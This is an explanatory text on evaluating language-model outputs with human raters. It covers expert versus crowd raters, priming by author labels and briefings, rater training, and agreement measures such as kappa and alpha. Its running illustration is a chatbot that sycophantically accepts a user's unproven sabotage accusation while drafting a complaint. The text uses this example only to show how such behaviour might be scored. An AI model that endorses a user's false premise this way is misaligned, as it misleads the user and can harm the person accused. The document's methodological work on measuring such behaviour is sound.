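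In an earlier example from machine translation, which Narayanan reviews, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-grade translations that crowdworkers had already scored. The two sets of scores ranked the translation systems quite differently. However, the translators used a different scoring method, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the method.

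Language models used as raters (LLM judges) tend to score more like experts than like lay people. Narayanan's largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with SummEval's experts and 0.04 with its crowd. In the study of empathy, the LLM judge's median weighted kappa was 0.60 with the experts and 0.30 with the crowd. An LLM judge that has been checked only against experts may therefore not score as ordinary users would.

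### Near-experts and deep experts

A computer scientist who grades a report on computer science may know little about its topic. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested whether this matters when grading long research reports written by AI systems. The study had only five graders, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Four had doctorates and one had a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics.

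For the near-expert group, the four computer scientists sorted existing questions into those within, near and outside their expertise. Each then graded reports on five questions, from within their expertise where possible and otherwise from near it. For the deep-expert group, all five people each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately and graded the reports that answered them. The two groups were largely the same people grading answers to different questions. One of the systems that wrote the reports also changed between the two settings.

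Each rater compared three reports per question. They marked irrelevant paragraphs, scored from 1 to 5 how well each report covered what they expected, and checked five to eight of its claims against the cited sources. The comparisons produced 60 pairs of reports in the near-expert setting and 75 in the deep-expert setting. Hwang and colleagues calculated how often the raters and an LLM judge agreed on which report in a pair was better or whether the two were tied.

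| Measure | Near-experts' agreement with the LLM judge | Deep experts' agreement with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of expected content | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Share of citations that support their claim | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Share of claims that citations fully support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four measures | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Deep experts agreed with the judge more often about relevance and less often about whether claims had full support. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature expect more evidence for a claim. Agreement on the other two measures barely changed, although the rank correlation for coverage fell from 0.49 to 0.21. These figures only compare each group with the judge, so they don't show which group gave higher scores.

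The samples are also too small to establish much. The 11-point rise for relevance would have a margin of error of about 17 points even if all the pairs were independent. The margin is probably wider because the pairs overlap, since each rater compared three reports on the same question. The deep experts had a second advantage. They wrote the questions, so they knew exactly what the person asking wanted, while a specialist grading answers to a stranger's question has to guess.

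In a follow-up, raters saw the LLM judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about relevance and reconsidered their answers. Near-experts and deep experts both insisted on their own answer in 15% to 17% of cases. In the remaining cases, near-experts were more likely to switch to the judge's answer, while deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. Showing raters an LLM judge's reasoning may therefore influence the less knowledgeable ones more, whether or not the judge is right.

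### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts with similar training can still use a rubric very differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists graded 360 replies that four language models wrote to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which model wrote it.

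The raters agreed poorly on every criterion. The intraclass correlation, which here estimates the share of variation in one rater's scores that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers often treat anything below 0.40 as poor. For all the criteria together it was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from the raters and from error.

Much of the disagreement was in one direction, with Rater A scoring higher than Rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The averages for five of the criteria show where they differed most.

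| Criterion | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Severity of potential harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |

The largest gap, 1.69 points, was on whether a reply made the model's limits clear and told the user when to seek professional help. With a pass mark of 3, the chatbot's replies would pass comfortably if A graded them and fail if C did.

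Raters also disagreed more on some dangerous subjects. Scores differed from the three raters' mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Replies about hallucinations produced as much disagreement as those about suicide, although Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm.

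In interviews after the grading, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed harmless replies, even if they did little good. B cared most about whether the person would keep talking and look for help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. C emphasised culture and circumstances, and wanted the chatbot to state its limits explicitly because it can't determine how isolated its user is or whom they could turn to.

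### Whether the psychiatrists' differences were principled

Jafari and colleagues argue that these outlooks are legitimate clinical philosophies and that the disagreement is therefore not measurement error. The gaps run in a consistent direction, which rules out pure chance. But an examiner who is merely strict would also be consistent, so consistency alone can't show that the scores reflect a principle.

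The boundaries criterion provides the best evidence for the argument, because raters A and C each applied a different rule that accounts for their scores. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and said in the interview that a reply could earn a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A thought it was enough for a reply to recommend professional help without posing as therapy.

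However, the two rules may come from the rubric rather than from psychiatry. The description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and then mentions overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. Neither description fits a reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep and sensibly sends the user to a doctor. C may have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on the sensible advice. If so, a clearer rubric would remove much of the gap without any rater having to change their clinical views.

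The harm scores are harder to fit into the argument. Jafari and colleagues interpret C's high scores on these two criteria to mean that C saw more danger in the replies, which would match C's low scores for empathy and boundaries. But on the printed rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C rated the replies as safer than the other two raters did. If C instead read the scale backwards, the scores contain the kind of error that the argument rules out.

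The team also infers that the raters understood the criteria differently, because empathy and boundaries scores were closely correlated for B (0.90) but hardly at all for C (0.05). But C gave nearly every reply the same boundaries score, which by itself would keep the correlation low.

The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so we can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. Psychiatrist C might be strict about disclaimers because of a cultural approach to psychiatry, a personal distrust of chatbots or a habit of reading rubrics literally. Jafari and colleagues picked the three psychiatrists for their variety, which may have widened the gaps between their scores. They also held the interviews after the grading, so the psychiatrists may have found reasons for scores they gave on instinct. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so we don't know how closely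 they would match their own scores a month later.

The study shows that three qualified people can hold stable and very different standards after 90 minutes of joint preparation. It is weaker evidence that these differences can't be fixed. Some may come from missing information. B said that each rater has to imagine who is receiving the reply and may imagine a different person, which a sentence about the user would fix. Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels.

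*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes interviews with senior experts about how they evaluate AI answers. Experts from different professions followed broadly the same steps and disagreed mainly about difficult cases. The researchers then refined their written standards until outside experts could apply them consistently. But raters who reason similarly can still give different scores. For example, raters A and C both considered whether a reply kept to the chatbot's proper role, but only C required the chatbot to state its limits explicitly.

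### Familiarity with the system being graded

Experts may also be too familiar with the system they are grading. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models answer real users' questions about climate change. Its main panel was 40 climate researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs. They spent two phases of the project editing and comparing answers drafted with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Later they compared the best of these edited answers and answers from four stronger models in 1,976 pairings, with three raters each.

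The team converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins. The researchers ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 last of the five, at 906, and gave 1,015 to both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the edited answers. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the higher-rated answer wins about 65% of the time. An LLM judge ranked GPT-5 first. Six senior scientists reviewed 72 of the pairings on which the researchers and the judge had disagreed, and ranked GPT-5 second. Huebscher and colleagues suspect familiarity bias. After seeing so many Gemini answers, the researchers may have come to prefer their style to GPT-5's terser, more mathematical one.

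The ratings for separate qualities partly fit this explanation. For presentation, the researchers rated Gemini 2.5 Pro far above GPT-5 (1,062 against 902), but for knowledge they rated the two about the same (970 and 975) and put the edited answers last. If familiarity did sway them, it seems to have affected their ratings for presentation more than those for knowledge.

But GPT-5 also supplied no images, and the researchers marked it down heavily for that. The senior scientists considered images less important. Their ratings have margins of error of about 115 points or more, so their ranking could easily be different in a larger sample. They had also edited the rubrics that the LLM judge used, so their agreement with the judge is less independent than it looks. Most importantly, there was no comparison group of similar researchers who had not seen Gemini's answers, so the effect of familiarity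 remains a plausible guess.

The project also had a panel of 17 people who run public workshops on climate change. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that this panel was worse than the researchers at telling good answers from bad, because it gave several kinds of answer similar ratings. Its ratings for three of the four kinds were within 16 points of each other. But the workshop leaders' ratings covered a wider range (82 points) than the researchers' (51), because the leaders gave much lower ratings to the answers that the researchers had edited. The two panels may simply have had different preferences. More than half of the workshop leaders had doctorates, so they are a poor guide to how the general public would rate the answers.

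### Answers that tell experts what they already know

Knowing a subject can change how much a reader values an answer. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compared two ways of having a language model analyse collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single request, and the other used several steps, including one to identify the documents' unstated assumptions. LLM judges from three model families preferred the stepwise analysis and rated it especially highly for surfacing assumptions.

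Four experts compared a simple analysis with a stepwise one without knowing which was which. Two preferred the simple version, one preferred the stepwise version, and one saw no real difference. The two who preferred the simple version thought the assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. The researchers conclude that LLM judges mistake rediscovered common knowledge for insight.

Four people are too few to show what experts in general prefer, and these four disagreed. The explanation is still useful to rubric writers. A hand surgeon learns nothing from reading that a set of studies assumes patients will do their exercises, but a health official new to the subject might learn a lot. If the rubric includes "insight" without specifying the intended reader, the surgeon can correctly give a 2 and the official a 4.

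### Choosing experts, intended users or both

An organiser can't choose the right panel before deciding what the score should represent.

| What the score should represent | Suitable raters |
|---|---|
| Whether an answer meets a professional standard | Specialists in that profession |
| Whether a particular behaviour occurs | People trained to recognise that behaviour |
| How a reply affects the person who receives it | People in that person's position |
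| How a generally informed reader would judge a report | Near-experts |

Specialists are hard to replace when quality depends on reasoning rather than a single right answer. Salinas et al. (2026) point out that two opposing legal answers can both be excellent if each meets the standards of the discipline. A rater without legal training would probably reward the answer with the more appealing conclusion. Hwang and colleagues recommend deep specialists for criteria that require detailed knowledge, but suggest near-experts for checking an LLM judge that should represent general users.

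Training in the behaviour being graded can matter more than knowledge of the subject. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot endorses unproven accusations needs raters who can tell sympathy from agreement. The trained counsellors usually could, but they disagreed with each other enough that two such raters are too few. A workplace lawyer could judge whether the team lead's complaint is well drafted, but might not notice that the chatbot had accepted the sabotage claim as fact.

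Crowdworkers are a convenient substitute for users, but not always a good one. In the study of empathy, they agreed only modestly with the people who had asked for support, though more than the experts did. In the study of endorsement, the lay raters judged replies to somebody else's distress. If the score should represent the user's experience, it's better to ask people who have brought their own problem to the chatbot.

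Many organisers will want to know whether users like a reply and whether it does something users don't notice. Chi and colleagues recommend measuring these separately, with user ratings for the experience and clinically informed ratings for the behaviour. Averaging the two hides the difference between them. If two experts give a reply a 4 and two users give it a 2, the average is 3. Replacing one user with a third expert who also gives it a 4 raises the average to 3.5, although the reply hasn't changed.

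The same problem can arise within a panel of experts. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they start grading and recording it with their scores. If one rater then gives nearly every reply a 2, the organiser can check whether that rater's stated outlook explains the scores, instead of asking for an explanation afterwards. Several raters would have to share each outlook, because otherwise the organiser couldn't separate its effect from that of the individual rater.

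## What raters read, are told and are taught before grading

After raters join a panel, the organiser gives them instructions and scored examples. They may also notice a file name that reveals which model wrote a reply, or remember a news story about that model. Information provided deliberately, like the examples, or by accident, like the file name, can cause priming, which is a change in scoring caused by something a rater encountered shortly before grading.

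To decide whether to give raters a fact, an organiser can ask whether changing it would change the correct score for the same reply. If the team lead had shown the chatbot proof of the sabotage earlier in the conversation, drafting the complaint would be reasonable, so raters need to see the earlier messages. They don't need the chatbot's name, because it doesn't affect the correct score.

### Examiners who learn a student's level

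Tanrıverdi-Köksal and Ortaçtepe (2017), in *Raters' Knowledge of Students' Proficiency Levels as a Source of Measurement Error*, studied how telling examiners a student's course level affects scores. Fifteen English teachers at a Turkish university scored videos of 12 students taking a speaking exam. The exam helps decide whether students know enough English to start their degrees, so the same standard applies to everyone and examiners don't need to know which course a student took that year. The teachers gave each student 1 to 4 points on each of five criteria, for a total between 5 and 20. At least five weeks later, they scored the same videos again, this time with each student's course level on the grading sheet.

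The researchers excluded scores from teachers who knew the student, which left 168 totals to compare. In the second session, 68 of them (40%) fell, 58 (35%) rose and 42 (25%) stayed the same. The changes ranged from one point to more than ten. Rises and falls nearly balanced, so the teachers as a group did not become clearly harsher or more lenient. Only one teacher's totals changed by a statistically significant amount: eight rose, one stayed the same and none fell.

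Learning a student's level could lead two teachers to change their scores in opposite directions. In the first session, a student from the middle course got 18 from one teacher and 10 from another. Once they knew her level, the first teacher gave her 8 and the second gave her 15. The first now found her vocabulary limited even though she was a middle-level student, while the second considered it adequate "for this level of student". The average of their two scores fell only from 14 to 11.5, although one score fell by ten points and the other rose by five.

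The study had no control group that scored the videos twice without learning the levels. People rarely give the same total twice. If each total contained a random error with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about three quarters of the totals would change on a second viewing anyway. The change in 75% of the totals is therefore weak evidence that the levels had any effect.

The teachers' comments are better evidence. They explained their thinking aloud as they scored, and in the second session 11 of the 15 mentioned the students' levels. So most had the information in mind, but it's impossible to tell how many points, if any, it added to or took off their scores.

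### Labels that name the author

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, included a comparison group. They took 30 passages from the English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 retell the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of two passages better matched a given style. Each person judged five of the 30 styles. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no author labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

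| Who chose | AI passage chosen, no labels | AI passage chosen, correct labels | AI passage chosen, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People and models both favoured whichever passage they thought a human had written. Haverals and Martin measure this bias as the difference in how often each group chose the AI passage under swapped and correct labels, which is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. For an organiser deciding whether to remove correct labels, the relevant comparison is with no labels, where correct labels made people 7.5 points less likely to choose the AI passage and models 19.6 points less likely.

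The models' bias was about as large when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may react differently.

Labels changed the models' choices even when the criterion was precise. One of the styles bans the letter "e", which the translated passage never uses and GPT-4's version uses nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs with correct labels, and in 64% when the label said a human had written it. People chose it less often when it was labelled as human, 18% compared with 39%, though only about 30 people judged this style under each set of labels.

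Haverals and Martin also compared the short reasons that the same model gave for its choice between the same two passages under correct and swapped labels. When both explanations discussed whether the passages followed the rules of the style, the argument switched sides in 30% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. Some of this switching may be ordinary inconsistency, since the models didn't always repeat their choices even when the labels stayed the same. The models also wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations may be justifications for the choice.

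If labels affect rubric scores in the same way, scoring several criteria separately won't remove the bias, because a rater can reinterpret each criterion to fit the label. The experiment didn't measure how many rubric points a label adds or removes, because evaluators only chose between two passages.

A label can also affect familiar and unfamiliar raters differently. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 Japanese readers to rate the supposed writers of short texts, then told them that AI had produced a certain percentage of each text and asked them to rate the writers again. The percentages were invented, and AI had written all the texts. Ratings of the writers' trustworthiness, competence and likeability fell more when the stated percentage was higher. The drops were generally smaller among readers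 who rated their own AI skills more highly.

Two raters who would agree about an unlabelled text may therefore disagree once they see the label, because one knows more about AI. However, these readers judged the author, and a reader can think less of an author without thinking less of the text. They also rated their own AI skills at the end, so their reactions to the disclosure may have influenced those ratings.

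### Descriptions of the model

Raters who know which model they are judging usually also know something about its reputation. In an experiment reported in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models. Before starting, they saw a page that either described the model correctly or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same company.

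Before using the model, people who had read an exaggerated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an understated one. Everyone then used the model to recreate an image, write to an employer about a job and invent funny acronyms. The gap was smaller afterwards, but it may understate the effect of the descriptions, because people who read exaggerated ones used weaker models on average. The evidence is less firm for a lasting effect than for the initial one, because the published significance tests cover only the gap before use.

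The descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work. GPT-5 graded the finished work without seeing the descriptions, and its scores depended on the model's actual capability. This is a good argument for having a model's outputs graded by someone who hasn't seen its marketing. But the comparison isn't a direct test of blinding, because users rated the model as a whole while GPT-5 graded individual pieces of work.

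People who used chatbots often, or felt comfortable with them, reacted to the descriptions about as strongly as everyone else, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. The team asked only about experience with chatbots in general, and someone who had used the specific model for months might pay less attention to a description of it.

Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity or measuring people's expectations of it so that an analyst can account for them.

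### Looking for new ideas or for copied ones

Instructions can also influence what raters expect to find. Two studies of AI-written research proposals gave reviewers very different instructions and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Nearly all the proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the results are weak evidence of how original AI research is now.

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 researchers to review proposals by people and by AI without knowing which were which. They used a language model to rewrite all the proposals in one style so that the source would be harder to guess. In a small test of this method, experts identified the source correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

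Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written documents and score them from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of existing methods). The instructions stated the study's hypothesis, that AI proposals contain a lot of plagiarism, and recommended a suspicious frame of mind: "Let me find the original paper to prove this point."

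In the final results, 36% of the documents had a score of 4 or 5, which Gupta and Pruthi count as plagiarism. The earlier papers' authors confirmed cases that made up 24% of all the documents. These included two of the four sample proposals that Si and colleagues had published. One used the same method as a 2023 paper but called its central component a "resonance graph" instead of a "weighted adjacency matrix".

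Gupta and Pruthi think the original reviewers missed this because they were judging novelty and feasibility, not looking for sources. The instruction probably made a difference, but the second study also used a different scale and mostly different proposals, and its experts could pick three out of five proposals on a topic they knew well. The original reviewers' form also encouraged them to search for earlier work and asked anyone who gave a low novelty score to name similar papers. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't new. To isolate the effect of the instruction, researchers would have to give each version to a similar group of experts and have both groups score the same proposals.

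The experts told to look for copying saw no human proposals, so we also can't tell from their results whether AI copies more than people do. A similar search might find just as much copying in human proposals. The two results are therefore compatible, because AI ideas could seem newer than human ones on average even if a quarter of them were copied.

Researchers whose earlier papers had allegedly been copied assessed 18 accusations of plagiarism and lowered six of them to a 3 or less, so by their judgment a third were false alarms. The true share could be higher, since some of these researchers may have been glad to claim credit for an idea. Nobody checked the documents the experts had cleared, so the number of missed copies is unknown.

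Telling raters to be suspicious makes sense when someone can check every accusation against evidence, as with a plagiarism claim, where others can read the paper that was allegedly copied. If Asha gives a chatbot reply a 4 for sycophancy, there is no source paper to consult. She should at least quote the sentence that led to the score and name the part of the rubric it meets, so that someone else can check her reasoning.

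### Reading about the behaviour

Asha and Ben haven't seen labels or suspicious instructions, but they have read papers about sycophancy. The experiments on labels, descriptions and instructions didn't vary what raters had read about a behaviour such as sycophancy or deception, so the effect of that reading can only be inferred from them. The warning-banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to testing it, but it used a brief warning, and participants judged a chatbot they had just talked to, not transcripts.

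Reading probably affects scores more broadly than a label does. A label on one reply can change how Asha reacts to that reply, while a paper about sycophancy may affect how she scores every reply. In the score formula, a label mainly changes reaction, and reading could also change severity. This makes the effect of reading harder to spot, because Asha can't score half the replies as if she had never read the papers.

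Someone who has read twenty papers about sycophantic chatbots may also expect to find sycophancy, much as Gupta and Pruthi's experts expected to find copying. She would then catch more real cases and raise more false alarms. But her reading could also lower her scores. If she has learned from the papers to save a 5 for chatbots that endorse obvious delusions, she may give the complaint draft only a 3.

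Asha also gets no feedback from reading papers on whether she has judged a new reply correctly, so reading alone may help her less than reading combined with feedback exercises. The Bad News game did more to help players tell real news from fake when they also did exercises with feedback.

There's no good reason to exclude people who have read about the subject, since they may notice things that others miss. It makes more sense to record what they have read. The review form used by Si and colleagues has a simple five-step scale for this:

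1. Has never read about the topic.
2. Has read at least one paper.
3. Has read several papers but published none.
4. Has co-authored at least one paper.
5. Has co-authored several papers or been first author of one.

Reviewers answered before seeing the proposal, and their average was 3.7. Step 3 of the scale is too broad for a panel like Asha's, because it covers anyone who has read between three and fifty papers. The scale also doesn't record which papers they read. An organiser should ask for titles, or at least the names of any benchmarks, because a rater who knows ELEPHANT may have learned to count sympathy as sycophancy.

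### Scored examples, practice and feedback

Training also gives raters information before they score, but its organiser wants it to change the scores. In *Rater Expertise in a Second Language Speaking Assessment*, Davis followed 20 experienced English teachers as they learned to score recordings from the TOEFL speaking test. In the first session, they had scored examples but no rubric. They then received the rubric, explanations of the examples' scores, and practice in which they saw the score each recording was supposed to get after they had tried scoring it. After this training, they completed three more scoring sessions. They scored 100 responses in each of the four sessions.

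Before training, the teachers had only the scored examples to guide them, but they were already about as consistent, and as similar in severity, as raters in real language tests. Training increased their agreement with one another and with the reference scores. The later sessions made little difference, although agreement with the reference scores continued to improve somewhat. Davis's project summary describes these gains but doesn't give their size.

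This suggests that examples can largely align raters' severity, while feedback helps raters agree about individual items. But everyone in the study received the training, so some of the improvement may come from having already scored 100 responses. The small gains in later sessions make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out, since practice often helps most at the start. The participants were also experienced teachers, and people who have never judged spoken English might benefit less from examples alone.

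Teachers who scored more accurately and consistently went back to the examples more often and took longer to decide. They may just have been more careful, but keeping the examples available during scoring takes almost no effort.

After training, the teachers also commented more on how well speakers developed a topic, probably because the training had included specific instructions about it. A briefing on sycophancy is therefore likely to make raters look harder for whatever it emphasises. If every example shows a chatbot agreeing with a factual error, raters may overlook a chatbot that quietly accepts an accusation.

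The previous item can influence a score too. Davis found a small but statistically significant correlation between the scores a teacher gave to consecutive speakers. If all raters see the replies in the same order, one unusually bad reply could affect every rater's score for the next. Giving each rater a different random order, as Tanrıverdi-Köksal and Ortaçtepe did with their videos, prevents this shared error.

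Even short training may reduce the effects of a rater's background. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), 82 untrained raters judged 112 recordings of English learners. About 20% of the variation in their scores was partly due to their backgrounds and attitudes, and the strongest predictor was whether they were native English speakers. Brief online training greatly reduced these effects among a subsample of especially harsh or lenient raters. Extreme raters tend to be less extreme when they rate again, even without training, so the result is more convincing if similar untrained raters changed less. The researchers claim only a short-term effect.

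Preparation doesn't always reduce disagreement between raters. The three psychiatrists who graded mental health replies still disagreed widely after 90 minutes of preparation. The Turkish teachers scored two practice videos, compared their scores on a board and discussed why they differed, but then gave one student totals that included 10, 12, 13 and 18. Both groups mainly discussed their scores with one another, whereas the teachers in Davis's study compared each practice attempt with a reference score. That could explain why training worked better in Davis's study, though the rubrics and subjects also differed.

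### How training can spread an error

Reference scores can be wrong, and raters learn a wrong score from feedback just as well as a right one. Suppose the person who writes the training for Asha's panel thinks sympathy is a form of flattery, and so gives a 4 to the sympathetic but honest reply to the team lead. That reply should get a 1 under the rule that Li, Barry and colleagues propose.

| | Asha | Ben | Carla | Dan | Largest gap between raters | Average error |
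|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After training | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The training removed the disagreement by making Carla and Dan as wrong as the others. Averaging the four scores doesn't correct the error, because all four are wrong in the same direction. Comparing the raters with the reference scores doesn't reveal it, because the error came from those reference scores.

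Raters can also come to agree more without an answer key, as SummEval's experts did once they could see one another's scores. Their agreement may have risen because they corrected real mistakes or because some of them gave in to a confident colleague.

A written reason for each reference score makes such errors easier to catch. To defend a 4 for the sympathetic reply, the trainer would have to name a fact the chatbot distorted or evidence it ignored, and the chatbot did neither. The organiser can also keep some anchor items out of the training. These are items whose correct scores are known independently of the raters being checked, and somebody other than the trainer should choose them. If raters agree more after training but move further from the correct scores on these items, they have learned a shared error from the training.

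### A briefing procedure

The following procedure combines what the studies did with what their results suggest. No experiment has tested it as a whole.

1. **Record what raters already know.** Before they see the rubric, ask how much they have read about the behaviour, which papers or benchmarks they remember, what field they work in and which chatbots they use regularly. Asking later would mix their earlier reading with the briefing.

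2. **Give everyone the same written briefing.** It should define the behaviour, explain each point on the scale and say whose point of view the score should represent. If raters need background, give them all the same short text instead of letting the curious ones look for their own. Keep a dated copy, because a change halfway through could look like a change in the replies.

3. **Include scored examples with reasons.** The examples should cover the whole scale and the cases that raters are likely to confuse. For sycophancy, that means a warm reply that stays honest and a cool, businesslike one that accepts a false premise. Raters should be able to look at them throughout the exercise.

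4. **Let raters practise with feedback.** They should score each practice item alone before seeing its reference score and the reason for it. If several raters reject a reference score for the same reason, check the score and the rubric before correcting the raters.

5. **Withhold cues that shouldn't affect the score.** Remove the names of models and authors, and don't reveal other raters' scores, expected scores or the result that the organiser hopes for. File names and the order of the replies can give away the same information.

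6. **Show each rater the replies in a different random order.** Include the whole conversation that led to each reply, so that nobody has to guess what the chatbot knew.

7. **Ask what got through.** During scoring, raters should mark any reply they have seen before. Afterwards, ask them to guess which model wrote a sample of the replies, what result they think the organiser expected and whether they read anything about the subject while the exercise was running.

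Raters need to know that they are scoring sycophancy, but not that the organiser expects a new model to be worse than an old one. The briefing also shouldn't say how common sycophancy is likely to be, because a rater who hears that a third of the replies are sycophantic may keep looking until a third of them seem so.

Hiding the source by rewriting everything in one style, as Si and colleagues did, works only if raters aren't judging style. Rewriting chatbot replies could remove the warmth or flattery that a sycophancy rubric is meant to measure. In that case it's better to keep the original wording and use the raters' guesses about which model wrote each reply to check how well the blinding worked. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, their scores may partly reflect the models' reputations.

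Some raters will know an item or its author despite these precautions. Tanrıverdi-Köksal and Ortaçtepe asked on the grading sheet whether the teacher knew or had taught each student, and excluded the scores where the answer was yes. A grading sheet for chatbot replies can likewise ask whether the rater has already seen the reply online. It's best to decide before scoring starts whether to exclude such scores, so that nobody can choose based on the result they prefer.

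An LLM judge needs a similar check, because papers or expected scores in its prompt can influence it too. To find out whether the briefing changed people's scores, an organiser would have to randomly assign raters to different versions of it.

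## Measuring disagreement between raters

The organiser of a scoring panel needs to know how much the raters disagree and whether some consistently score higher than others. Most agreement coefficients combine the two into one number, and some leave out consistent differences between raters.

Suppose Carla, who hasn't read about sycophancy, and Asha, who has, score the same six replies. (The scores are invented.)

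| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Asha | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |

Asha scores every reply one point higher than the other rater. Depending on which common coefficient is used, their agreement ranges from −0.29, which is worse than chance, to a perfect 1.

### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is exact agreement:

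exact agreement = replies with identical scores ÷ all replies

Exact agreement between Carla and Asha is 0 out of 6. This measure is easy to explain, but it treats a one-point gap the same as a four-point gap. It can also be high when neither rater reads carefully, since two raters who give nearly every reply a 1 will usually match.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for matches that would happen by chance:

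kappa = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is exact agreement, which is 0 here. Pe is how often the raters would match if each kept their own mix of scores but handed them out at random. Carla gave a 2 to two of the six replies and Asha gave a 2 to one, so the chance that both give a 2 is 2/6 × 1/6, or 2/36. The same calculation gives 4/36 for a 3 and 2/36 for a 4. Scores of 1 and 5 add nothing because Asha never gave a 1 and Carla never gave a 5. Pe is therefore 8/36, or 0.22, and kappa is (0 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22) = −0.29.

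Plain kappa suits categories that have no order, such as the type of error in a reply. On a five-point scale it's usually better to give partial credit for near misses, as weighted kappa does:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is either the gap between two scores (linear weights) or the square of that gap (quadratic weights). Carla's and Asha's scores always differ by one point, so the observed penalty is 1 with either kind of weight. The penalty expected by chance is the average over all 36 pairings of one of Carla's six scores with one of Asha's, which is 1.33 with linear weights and 2.83 with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.25 with linear weights and 0.65 with quadratic weights. A published weighted kappa means little without knowing which weights were used.

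### Why lopsided scores lower kappa

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz et al., 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 of the 60 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18.

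One examiner passed 58 of the dogs and the other passed 53, so they would have agreed on about 86% by chance, which left little room to do better than chance. The team then changed the data so that the agreed cases were split almost evenly between passes and fails. There were still seven disagreements, but chance agreement fell to 50% and kappa rose to 0.77.

The 0.18 reflects real disagreement rather than a quirk of the formula. Of the eight dogs that at least one examiner failed, the examiners agreed on only one. This should worry a breeder who relies on the test to catch affected dogs. If few replies in a sycophancy exercise are sycophantic, raters can likewise agree about all the ordinary replies and hardly ever about the sycophantic ones.

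A better response to a lopsided distribution is to report agreement separately for each category:

agreement on fails = 2 × (items both raters failed) ÷ (first rater's fails + second rater's fails)

For the dogs, this measure is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 7), or 22%, for fails, compared with 94% for passes. Some researchers report an adjusted kappa, which for two categories equals 2 × Po − 1. It is 0.77 for the original data, but it only rescales exact agreement, so it doesn't show the low agreement on fails.

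### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa requires two raters who have both scored every item. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do ÷ De

Do is the average disagreement between scores of the same reply. De is the average disagreement between any two scores in the pool, whichever reply or rater they came from. An alpha of 0 means that two scores of the same reply are no closer than two scores picked at random.

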